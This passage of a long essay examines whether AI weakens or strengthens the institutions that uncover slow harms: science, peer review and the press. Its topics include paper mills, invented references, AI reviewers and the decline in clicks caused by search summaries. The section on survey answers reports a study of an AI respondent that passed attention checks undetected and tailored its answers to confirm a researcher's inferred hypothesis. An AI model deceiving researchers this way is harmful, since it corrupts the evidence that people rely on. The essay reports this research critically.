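The doctors may have found fewer adenomas without AI for reasons other than lost skill. The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which was also below the rate before AI was introduced, although randomised trials have generally found that this kind of AI raises detection. That shortfall might be chance, but it is some evidence that the patients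 or the workload had changed too.

A randomised experiment avoids that problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, which the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin gave 52 mostly junior software engineers tasks that used an unfamiliar programming library. Half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The assistant did not make them significantly faster either. Those who asked it to explain things learned more than those who had it write the code. Anthropic sells such assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

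Judging by these two studies, people probably lose some skill, at least when they let AI do the part of the job that would have taught them something. Both studies were short, though, and neither included reporters, lawyers or epidemiologists. Losing the ability to work without AI does little harm as long as the AI works. A doctor who always has reliable AI may miss fewer cancers than one who never had it. The loss matters when the AI misses something, and AI may well miss a harm that nobody has described yet.

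### When institutions no longer need people

Hartzog and Silbey expect AI to damage institutions through its effects on the people who work in them, even when it works as intended. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry about what happens when institutions no longer need those people. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human labour and thought. They think this dependence is easy to underestimate because we have never seen a society without it. About 60 per cent of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, so the economy mostly consists of people producing things for other people.

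If AI becomes cheaper and better than people at nearly everything, competition will push companies and governments to replace people with it, because those that hold back will lose to their rivals. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the change harder to resist. All of this can happen without an AI system seeking power or a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

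Kulveit and colleagues say that similar arguments could apply to research and law, but they do not develop them. One consequence for bodies that correct errors would be fewer witnesses. Companies that hid harms needed employees to run the tests, file the memos and keep quiet, and some of those employees talked. Brown & Williamson accused a paralegal of taking its tobacco papers. An AI system that files such papers may never copy them for a member of Congress. But a department run by AI may also record far more than one run by people, which would leave more evidence for litigants to obtain through discovery.

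Governments might also have less reason to act. The American states that sued the tobacco companies did so because their citizens' illnesses cost them money. When one institution failed in the past, another sometimes compensated, as the courts did when regulators failed to stop DuPont. If the same economic pressure weakens all of them together, none may be able to compensate for the others.

Institutions' dependence on people did not prevent leaded petrol. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions have produced terrible outcomes while relying on people, and claim only that this reliance limits how bad outcomes can get, because a system that fails to meet basic human needs eventually collapses. Diffuse harms rarely come near that limit. A child who loses five IQ points still grows up to work and pay taxes, so employers and governments can carry on without noticing. The protection that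 Kulveit and colleagues fear losing was therefore already weak against such harms. Most of the protection came from people's ability to investigate, sue and vote, and losing that ability would matter much more.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They treat inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use those products well as separate steps. Factories got little benefit from electricity until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use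 has grown a great deal since then.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the health software company Epic. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, which gives them time to adapt.

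Their main recommendation is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover. They favour measures such as legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, early warning systems and several regulators rather than one. All of these would help with slow harms, whatever caused them.

Narayanan and Kapoor have limited hope for watchdogs that get no outside help. They list the decline of the free press among AI's risks, and suggest that governments tax AI companies to fund journalism. A tax would threaten a newspaper's independence less than a donation would, because the company could not withdraw the money after a hostile story, though a government might. In *Could AI slow science?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025), they doubt that gains for individual scientists add up to faster science, and say AI has so far been "an unhealthy shock to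 science". They differ from Hartzog and Silbey mainly in thinking that institutions can still adapt.

Their view has two weaknesses for slow harms. First, cigarettes and leaded petrol were also normal technologies that spread over decades, and institutions used most of that ample time to respond badly. Second, the limits on adoption are weakest in much of the work that watchdogs do. A hospital may need a regulator's approval for an AI device, but nobody needs a licence to have a chatbot draft a scientific paper, a press release or a complaint to a court. A company that wants to manufacture doubt can adopt AI immediately, while the agency that must respond may spend a year on procurement.

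Kapoor and Narayanan concede part of this in a 2026 sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They still prefer resilience to tight controls on AI, but admit that the United States is "not great at normal policymaking". They had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides support.

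So far they look right about jobs. They cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers but found American unemployment below 5 per cent, with pay and employment rising even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable. By those measures, the mass replacement of workers that Kulveit and colleagues describe had not begun by mid-2026. Kulveit's group would reply that people can lose influence gradually during a boom, and that ordinary economic statistics may not show it.

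### Building AI to find facts

Others think the outcome depends on what people decide to build. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, whom Hartzog and Silbey quote, argue that AI could make bureaucracies easier to understand, but they set three conditions: particular people must remain accountable, staff must be able to verify that the system works, and an agency should use AI only where it does not reduce its legitimacy or its care for the public. Hartzog and Silbey reply that such safeguards rarely survive where people are under pressure to make money or finish quickly.

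*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system could feasibly have recognised as too likely to be false. Independent bodies would test systems against this standard before and after release. This would help against careless errors and deliberate propaganda, but less against mistakes that experts share. An AI system that met the standard in 1960 would probably have repeated Robert Kehoe's view that lead in the body was natural, because nearly all the research supported it.

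Researchers have also built AI to help people reason together. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a system that reads a group's opinions, drafts a statement its members can agree on, and revises it after their criticism. In experiments with several thousand people in Britain, participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Such a system could help a community decide what to do about a known harm, but finding the harm is a different problem. The scientists who examined leaded petrol in the 1920s agreed on a statement, but the government did not carry out the further research they asked for.

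### What would settle the disagreement

These arguments are hard to compare while they stay general. They do imply different answers to four questions that researchers can investigate.

| Question | If AI weakens watchdogs | If AI strengthens them |
|---|---|---|
| Does checking keep pace with volume? | Papers, articles and court filings multiply faster than anyone can check them | Reviewers, editors and judges use AI to check as fast as others use it to write |
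| Does anyone still pay for new evidence? | Money moves from fieldwork and reporting to cheap reworking of known facts | Savings on routine work pay for more measurement and reporting |
| Do errors become shared? | Watchdogs that use the same few systems overlook the same harms | Different systems and human checks catch each other's mistakes |
| Does detection widen? | Output grows, but harms come to light no sooner | AI finds patterns in records that nobody had time to read |

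AI could make harms much easier to notice without making their causes easier to identify. An AI system that read every death certificate in a country might have detected the rise in lung cancer years before Doll and Hill did, but it could not have attributed the rise to cigarettes without separate records of who smoked. Attribution could even become harder if funders decided that existing data were enough.

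To learn whether AI weakens or strengthens these institutions, researchers could compare fields or places that adopted it early with similar ones that adopted it late, counting the harms each found and the false alarms each raised. This would be more informative than measuring output, since the number of papers and news stories could double in either case. Such comparisons will become harder as the remaining fields and places adopt AI.

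## Does AI make scientists better or worse at finding harms?

Scientists who look for slow harms have to tell a real effect from chance, bias and fraud, and then persuade other people that they have. AI has made it much easier both to write a plausible study and to check one for mistakes. So far the easier writing has had the larger effect, much of it involving the data that epidemiologists use to look for harms.

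### Papers mined from health surveys

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is an American government survey that collects data from interviews, physical exams and blood tests of about 10,000 people in each two-year round. An early round recorded the fall in Americans' blood lead in the late 1970s. The data are free to download, and the latest round has more than 700 variables, so a computer program can look for a link between almost any exposure and almost any illness.

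Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for papers that used NHANES to link a single factor to a single health condition. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, so it can't explain the jump that year. Ready-made software for downloading the survey data had already made such papers easy to produce, and Suchak and colleagues suspect that *paper mills*, businesses that sell mass-produced manuscripts to researchers who need publications, used this software.

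Twenty-eight of the papers each linked one factor to depression. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. A team that tests 28 factors should expect one or two false positives, and should apply a stricter standard. If 28 teams test one factor each, none of them feels obliged to do so. When Suchak and colleagues applied a stricter standard to all 28 results together, 13 were still significant.

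The list mixed industrial hazards with vitamin C and bad teeth. Blood cadmium and PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes PFOA, survived the correction, while organophosphate pesticides and ethylene oxide did not. The correction deals only with chance, so it can't establish that PFAS are harmful or that the pesticides are safe. It may also be too lenient, since nobody knows how many other factors researchers tested and did not write up. The 28 papers give toxicologists little help in deciding which of these exposures deserves a proper study.

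Researchers can also choose which years to analyse. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, only four used all the available data. Two of the 14 examined the measure's link with diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had data for 1999 to 2020. There may be innocent reasons for such choices, but researchers who try different years until a result appears can easily get a false one.

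Many of the papers are near-copies. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) found 411 NHANES papers that examined the same exposure and the same outcome in the same population as another paper. There were 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. To test how easily AI could produce such papers, the researchers had chatbots rewrite three published studies with slightly altered numbers. Each rewrite took about two hours, and a leading plagiarism detector gave no result that would have alerted an editor.

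Repetition makes weak findings look strong. In NHANES, people with low vitamin D are more often depressed, but the link disappeared in one careful analysis that accounted for diet quality and whether people could reliably get enough food. Maupin and colleagues found three simpler papers that reported the link. Those three had 30 citations, compared with 2 for the careful analysis, so a reader who judged by the number of papers or citations would get the wrong answer.

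The problem extends beyond one survey. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) examined 36 health datasets and found signs that paper mills had exploited nine of them. Researchers published 23,005 papers using those nine in 2025, three times as many as in 2022 and 11,577 more than expected from the earlier trend. One of the nine, CDC WONDER, includes American death records, the kind of data that first pointed to the rise in lung cancer. Another collects reports of suspected drug reactions, and the GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) warns that poor analyses could obscure the real signals in those reports.

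The 11,577 papers above the forecast are not all bad, because some may reflect a real rise in interest that past trends could not predict. Output grew 4.2-fold in China and 1.9-fold elsewhere, which suggests that pressure to publish contributed to the increase as well as AI.

Ide and Nakayama (2026) report in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* that two large publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, have stopped considering papers based on NHANES alone. Asking for a second source of evidence is sensible, but it makes publishing harder for a student who finds a real pollutant effect in the free NHANES data and can't afford any other data.

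### Why most alerts are false

Even an honest and competent search of such data produces mostly false alarms, because few of the possible links are real. The papers that Suchak and colleagues collected covered 169 factors and 138 health conditions, or about 23,000 possible pairs. Suppose an AI system tests 20,000 pairs, of which 200 (one in a hundred) reflect a real effect. If it detects 80 per cent of the real effects and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other pairs, it will report 160 real effects and 990 false ones.

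The system will flag 160 real effects. It will also flag 5 per cent of the 19,800 pairs with no effect, which is 990, so 86 per cent of its 1,150 alerts will be false. If researchers then test every flagged pair again in a different group of people, with the same accuracy, a much smaller share of the pairs flagged both times will be false alerts.

| Assumed share of real effects | Stage | Real effects flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
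|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | First search | 160 | 990 | 14% |
| 1 in 100 | Repeated in new people | 128 | about 50 | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | First search | 16 | 999 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Repeated in new people | about 13 | about 50 | 20% |

The second test has to use new people, because rerunning the analysis on the same survey mostly reproduces the same chance patterns. Three papers on vitamin D from one dataset therefore provide little more evidence than one. Testing new people does not remove every error, though. If poor diet causes both low vitamin D and depression, the misleading link between them will appear in the second group too, and only a better comparison will expose it.

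Making the system sensitive enough to catch every real effect would add only 40 to the list and leave the 990 false alarms in place. A stricter threshold would remove many false alarms, but it would also discard weak effects, and diffuse harms are often weak effects spread over many people.

The search is still worth doing, because its list contains 160 real effects and no human team would test 20,000 pairs by hand. But the C8 Science Panel took about seven years to reach its conclusions on one chemical, and nobody could investigate 1,150 alerts that thoroughly.

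### Fraud and invented references

That calculation assumed honest data. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill products doubles every 1.5 years, while the total number of scientific papers doubles every 15 years. They gathered their data by early 2024, so most of this growth came before generative AI could have contributed much. Some of the growth may reflect people looking harder for fraud.

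Fraud is concentrated in certain subfields. Retractions peaked at about 4 per cent of papers on microRNAs (small molecules that regulate genes) and cancer, but were about 0.1 per cent for the gene-editing method CRISPR. A scientist in one field may hardly notice the problem, while others have to check every result before building on it. Journals are also slow to retract fraudulent papers. Richardson and colleagues examined 2,213 papers that appeared to share images with other papers, which means the experiments can't have happened as described. Journals had retracted only 34 per cent of them.

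AI also removes some of the clues that investigators rely on. One established method is to search for "tortured phrases", the strange synonyms that older rewriting software inserted to get past plagiarism checks. The three manuscripts that Maupin and colleagues made with chatbots contained none.

AI systems also invent references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to real publications. Some references have always failed to match, usually because of formatting or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the rise above the pre-chatbot level. They estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 in the four collections they studied. Most affected papers had only a few, which looks more like careless use of AI than wholesale fabrication. Peer review did little to stop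 them. In a set of biology preprints, 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained in the published versions.

A second audit, published in The Lancet, found a similar trend but far fewer invented references. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), one biomedical paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, and one in 277 did in the first weeks of 2026. By the end of 2025, the rate worked out at roughly 0.013 per cent of the references checked. Zhao and colleagues put the figure for biomedical papers at 0.27 per cent in August 2025, about twenty times as high. The Lancet team started with references that had a database identifier, which an invented paper may well lack, and this could explain much of the gap.

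The detectors can also be badly wrong. The first version of an audit of 50 review papers about AI language models reported that 17 per cent of their references were phantoms. After the researchers rechecked the source files, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) put the true rate at about 0.14 per cent. The rest of the original figure came from errors in extracting and classifying the references.

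An invented reference can do more harm in a review article that doctors or regulators use to decide whether a chemical is safe than in most other papers. The Lancet audit found that the rate of invented references was 57 per cent higher in review articles than in other papers. Invented references are still the easiest of these problems to solve. A publisher can have software look up every cited title before sending a manuscript to reviewers, and have a person check the ones it can't find.

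### Survey answers from machines

Doll and Hill's almoners interviewed patients in person. Many researchers now pay people to fill in questionnaires online, and AI can fill them in too. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent that passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 standard attention checks. It could also infer the researcher's hypothesis and give answers that confirmed it.

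This shows that AI can take surveys undetected, but not that it often does. A study funded by the survey company Prolific found that fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers looked machine-written, compared with 16 per cent of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* quotes the lead author, a Prolific employee, as saying that even the suspicious responses were poor enough to have come from old-fashioned bots. Westwood objected that outsiders could not test the company's detector. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood withheld his code, and argue that passing a quality check is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members. Two of them have worked for or advised Prolific.

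Study participants who use AI to help with their answers may be a bigger problem. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45 per cent of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question, though some may not have been using a chatbot.

Survey answers generated by software can hide a real harm or suggest one that doesn't exist. Suppose an illness affects 10 per cent of exposed people and 5 per cent of others, so exposure doubles the risk. If 16 per cent of the answers in each group come from software that reports the illness 7.5 per cent of the time, the survey will show rates of 9.6 and 5.4 per cent, making the risk appear only 1.8 times as high. In a small study, that could make a clear result uncertain. If the software infers the hypothesis and answers accordingly, the error goes the other way, and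 the survey may show an effect where there is none.

AI-generated survey answers do less damage to studies that also take physical measurements. NHANES examines people in person, and the C8 study could compare what people reported with the PFOA in their blood. The danger is greatest for harms that researchers can detect only by asking people, such as anxiety, poor sleep or changed habits.

### How an accused company could use the noise

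Tobacco and lead companies only needed to keep people unsure whether their products were harmful, which took money, laboratories and scientists with good reputations. A company could now do some of that with public data and a chatbot. It could test the link between its chemical and a disease in many combinations of years, ages and sexes, and publish only the analyses that showed no link, each of which might be accurate on its own.

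A company whose chemical had been linked to depression could also point to existing literature that proposes more than twenty other causes, from blood pressure to vitamin D. If an independent researcher had found the link by searching a large dataset, the company's lawyers could truthfully say that most such findings are false. And if an honest paper contained an invented reference, they could easily use it to discredit the rest of the paper.

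AI can also be used to mass-produce critical letters to journals. *The crisis of manufactured scholarship* reports that after generative AI became common, the number of authors who published ten or more letters in their first year of writing them rose by 376 per cent. Editors described formulaic critiques arriving within days of a study's publication. The prolific letter writers seem to want longer publication lists, but a company could use the same method to make it look as though many experts doubted a finding.

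None of these studies documents a company doing any of this, but companies have long had an incentive to do it, and it now costs less. Confusion also helps a false defence of a product but not a true accusation, because the accuser has to convince a regulator or a court.

### AI as a reviewer

Before publication, the main defence against bad papers is peer review, in which other scientists criticise a manuscript. Reviewers are short of time, and many have turned to AI. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written reviews and applied it to samples from an AI conference, ICLR, and the journal Nature Communications. It flagged almost no reviews from 2022 or 2023, but it flagged 20 per cent of the conference's reviews and 12 per cent of the journal's from 2025. The AI-detection company Pangram independently classed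 21 per cent of reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-written.

AI reviews of scientific papers have some value. In a study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and related journals. Some criticisms were by the papers' original reviewers and others by three AI systems. The scientists judged 82 to 86 per cent of the AI criticisms correct, depending on the system, compared with 92 per cent for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79 per cent for the worst.

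Between 14 and 18 per cent of the AI criticisms were false alarms, but the correct ones tended to be more important than those of the human reviewers. For the best AI system, 60 per cent of criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48 per cent for the best human. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made. These systems were current in late 2025, and newer ones are probably better.

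The AI systems could also open a paper's files and run its code, which human reviewers rarely have time to do. In one case, the AI reviewer ran a paper's program on a difficult input and the program crashed. The AI conference AAAI obtained AI reviews for its 2026 submissions in less than 24 hours. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the authors and reviewers who answered a survey preferred the AI reviews to human reviews on technical accuracy and some other measures.

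Kim and colleagues nevertheless recommend using AI alongside human reviewers rather than in place of them. The AI systems often lacked knowledge of how a particular subfield works, and they were much more likely than people to repeat each other's criticisms.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) measures how many errors AI overlooks. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI systems. The best system caught 71, for about 30 cents a paper, and all the systems together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information that a reader would need. In one paper he had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and none of the reviews mentioned that some measures might be missing.

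That weakness matters for detecting harms, because a company with something to hide is more likely to leave out a bad result than to make an arithmetic mistake. Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers. Some of the comments that did not match a planted error will have been about real faults in the originals, but others were probably wrong, so an editor would still need an expert to go through them.

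AI could do more good by rerunning published analyses. Free access to NHANES data attracts paper mills, but it would also make them easier to catch, because a program could repeat each new paper's calculation using every available year and report how many similar tests other people had already tried. Suchak and colleagues did something like this by hand for depression.

### Why medicine is harder to check than mathematics

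Automatic checking works best in mathematics. In 2012 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier and his colleagues completed a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a landmark result about finite groups, after about six years of work. Writing out a proof in enough detail for a computer to check can expose errors and gaps that human readers missed.

This is possible because a proof contains everything needed to judge it. Once a person or an AI system has written it in a formal language, a small program can confirm that each line follows from the ones before. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend, but they don't have to trust the proof's author, and false alarms are rare.

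A claim about people's health depends on facts outside the paper. An AI reviewer could have confirmed the arithmetic, and perhaps the laboratory methods, behind Robert Kehoe's claim that lead in the body was natural. It might also have flagged the possibility that his comparison group had been exposed to lead, but checking this took measurements of old ice and ancient bones. Doll and Hill could check for biased interviewing only because their interviewers had questioned some patients who were wrongly thought to have lung cancer.

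Computing can't remove the delay before a slow harm appears. If a chemical causes cancer after twenty years, researchers must wait or find records and stored samples from people exposed long ago. AI can make searching those records much faster, if someone kept them.

### Harms outside the data

If AI helps scientists get more from existing data, they may spend less time on questions for which no data exist. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined this by using a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers had used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.85 times as many citations, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. But AI use was associated with a 4.63 per cent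 reduction in the range of topics studied and a 22 per cent fall in scientists' engagement with each other's work.

These are correlations, and ambitious scientists in data-rich fields may have adopted AI first. Physics World notes that the papers date from 1980 to 2025, so most of the AI involved was older than chatbots. The 4.63 per cent reduction is not large, but which topics are studied less matters more for slow harms than the size of the reduction. Chemistry World's *AI research tools benefit individual scientists but may slow scientific progress* says the narrowing may favour the areas richest in data.

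There is usually little data on a harm that nobody suspects. Researchers can use NHANES to find the effects of a chemical only if someone decided to measure it. Before Clair Patterson's work, there was no dataset of lead in the bodies of people who lived before industry. His question would have looked unpromising to anyone who chose projects by how quickly an AI system could produce a result. Scientists who choose projects that way, and lose practice in fieldwork as a result, would be less likely to collect such data.

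AI does not have to narrow what scientists study. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins, gave biologists a starting point for studying proteins whose structure nobody had determined. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on those proteins then rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins with known structures. They found no similar shift yet in early drug development. AlphaFold also did not replace measurement, since researchers kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate.

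AlphaFold's designers could train it on protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring and sharing. There is no comparable record of what most industrial chemicals do to people over thirty years. An AI system could help choose which chemicals to study first and analyse the results as they came in, but researchers would still have to recruit people, store their blood and keep in touch with them until some fell ill.

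## Does AI leave the press able to investigate?

Scientists who only reanalyse existing surveys will miss a harm that nobody has measured, and so will newspapers that only rewrite what others have published. Catching such a harm takes *original reporting*, journalism that brings new facts into the public record. Whether newspapers can still do it depends on what their reporters can find and who pays them to look. AI has made it much easier to find things in large collections of documents. But fewer people now visit news websites, partly because search engines show AI-generated answers, and many newsrooms depend on those visits for income.

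### Searching a hundred thousand documents

The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) reviewed 44 studies for *AI Applications in Investigative Journalism* (2026) and concluded that AI helps investigative reporters mainly by letting them handle far more data. One of its examples is the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's 2016 investigation of American doctors, published years before ChatGPT. Newer projects follow much the same steps.

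The reporters wanted to know how many doctors had gone on practising after sexually abusing patients. Each state disciplines its own doctors, and no public list covered the whole country, so the reporters wrote programs to download disciplinary orders from the states' websites, and collected more than 100,000 documents. The orders often described abuse in vague language, so searching for a single phrase would have missed many cases. The reporters instead used a machine-learning program that learned from examples which words tend to appear in relevant documents, then estimated the probability that each remaining document was relevant. That left about 6,000 likely cases, according to CNTI. The reporters read those themselves and found that regulators had disciplined more than 2,400 doctors for sexual misconduct involving patients, and that about half of these doctors still had a licence.

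At five minutes a document, one person working full-time would take more than four years to read all 100,000, but about three months to read 6,000. The filter leaves the other 94,000 unread, but reporters can estimate what they have missed by reading a random sample of them. If they read 600 and found no abuse, they could be fairly confident that fewer than about one in 200 of the rest described any. That could still mean up to about 470 documents, so reporters should present a count made this way as a minimum.

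The New York Times has built similar methods into a spreadsheet-like tool called Cheatsheet, which it described in its entry for a journalism award. A reporter uploads material such as public records or video transcripts and chooses from a menu of "recipes", which are tested AI procedures for jobs like extracting quotations, translating or classifying. The reporter can run several recipes in sequence until the material is in rows and columns that a person can review. The work in Atlanta needed people who could program, but hundreds of Times journalists now use Cheatsheet, whatever their technical skills.

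When the US Justice Department released its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, the Times faced roughly 3 million pages, 1.1 million emails and 200,000 images and videos. It built an AI agent that answered reporters' questions about the files within minutes and cited the documents behind each answer. In another investigation, reporters collected 525,000 images posted by Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. They used one image-recognition model to detect women and another to detect sexual content, and concluded that at least 41 per cent of the posts probably contained sexualised images of women. These examples come from an award entry, which leaves out searches that led nowhere, so they do not show how often these tools produce a story.

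Other projects have come closer to the slow damage that newspapers tend to miss. Reporters at Grist, an environmental news site, used a statistical model to predict which Texas oil wells their owners would abandon. In Southeast Asia, journalists and scientists used satellite images to find and measure the loss of protected forests, then compared the locations with land registers and maps of company concessions to work out who was responsible.

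### Checking every match

The Times trains its reporters to treat AI output as leads, and they check every quotation or finding against the original document before publishing it. AI systems still invent details that sound plausible. CNTI reports that some newsrooms have abandoned AI tools that were good at spotting anomalies, because the newsrooms could not rely on the results. Many investigative teams also prefer simpler methods, such as decision trees, to more powerful ones, because a person can follow how a decision tree sorted the records.

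How much checking a story needs depends on its claim. A few misclassified images would hardly change the Grok percentage, and reporters can estimate the error rate by checking a sample. But a story that names a doctor as an abuser has to be right about that doctor. If a program flagged 6,000 documents and 98 per cent of the flags were correct, a newspaper that published the whole list would make 120 false accusations. Journalists investigating corruption in several African countries have used software that links slightly different spellings of a company's name across government records and leaked papers. Similar names may belong to different companies, so somebody has to check each match.

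AI therefore speeds up reading much more than checking. Investigations also differ so much that a tool made for one is often little use for the next. CNTI concludes that AI helps with particular tasks without greatly reducing the total labour, and that advertising and public relations gain more from it. Investigative reporting then becomes more expensive by comparison, and reporters have more reason to leave for better-paid work in those industries. The press office of a company accused of causing a slow harm may gain more from AI than the newspaper investigating it.

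### Facts that nobody has written down

All these investigations began with existing records. Current AI systems cannot produce or verify facts that people have not yet put into digital form, and companies and governments often withhold the records that matter most.

The Epstein case shows how much an investigation depends on people. In 2018, before most of the Epstein files were public, Julie K. Brown of the Miami Herald identified about 80 women who said that Jeffrey Epstein had abused them as girls, and located about 60. Eight agreed to talk to her, four of them on video. Federal prosecutors charged him the following year. An AI agent can search three million pages in minutes, but Brown had far less to search when she began, and the women had to decide whether to trust her.

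An employee deciding whether to give a newspaper a damaging memo about an industrial harm will want to know who else will see it, and what the newspaper would do if a court demanded the name of its source. If the newsroom uses an outside company's AI to read the memo, the employee has to worry about that company too. CNTI lists information security among the concerns about relying on technology companies for these tools.

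Local reporters are the most likely to hear that a farmer's cattle are dying, and they seem to use AI less for investigation than the Times does. *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (Cifliku and Heuer, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 local journalists in western Germany, who used AI mainly to help with text and rarely to analyse data. They were willing to use it to find stories in data but knew little about what it could do. Twenty-one interviews in one region can't show what is typical, but training and simpler tools might help reporters like these more than a better AI model would.

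### How AI answers reduce visits

News websites earn money by showing visitors advertisements and selling some of them subscriptions. *AI answers*, which are replies from chatbots and search engines that give the content of web pages, threaten both because readers can get that content without visiting the pages. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that often appear above its search results, have been studied most closely.

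The best evidence on the effect of AI Overviews comes from a randomised experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). In the experiment, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. Google worked as usual for 396 of them. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95 per cent of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure. The remaining participants used Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many dropped out or evaded it that their results are only suggestive.

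| Type of search | Measure | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview | Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced an overview | Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Google produced no overview | Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Google produced no overview | Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

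When Google produced an overview, showing it to users reduced their clicks to outside websites by 38 per cent, or 39.8 per cent in a revised analysis. When Google produced no overview, the extension had nothing to remove, and the small differences between the groups could be due to chance. Google produced overviews for about 42 per cent of searches, so they reduced clicks from all searches by roughly 15 per cent. The overall reduction would grow if Google showed overviews more often.

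Google has said that people who click through from a page with an overview are more valuable visitors. Agarwal and Sen report in ProMarket that these visitors stayed no longer on the websites and were just as likely to leave quickly. Links inside the overviews supplied only about 8 per cent of clicks. Removing the overviews did not measurably change how satisfied people were with their searches. The experiment covered all kinds of websites but only desktop computers, so the effect on news sites could be larger or smaller.

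Two other studies found differences in the same direction, but of different sizes. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used the browsing records of 900 people, who clicked a search result on 8 per cent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on only 1 per cent of visits. Google may show overviews mostly for simple questions that need no further reading, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference the overviews caused. In the first version of *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared Wikipedia's English articles with the same articles in other languages and estimated that overviews reduced daily traffic to the English articles by about 15 per cent. Many of the searches in their data would not have displayed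 an overview, which makes the effect look smaller.

### Why the traffic figures disagree

Figures on traffic to news sites look contradictory. Google Search sent hundreds of publishers 40 per cent fewer visits in July 2026 than a year earlier, according to Chartbeat, an analytics company cited in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The fall was twice as steep as in the previous year. Yet average page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6 per cent between 2024 and 2025, which *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (Axios, 2026) describes as normal for a year with few elections.

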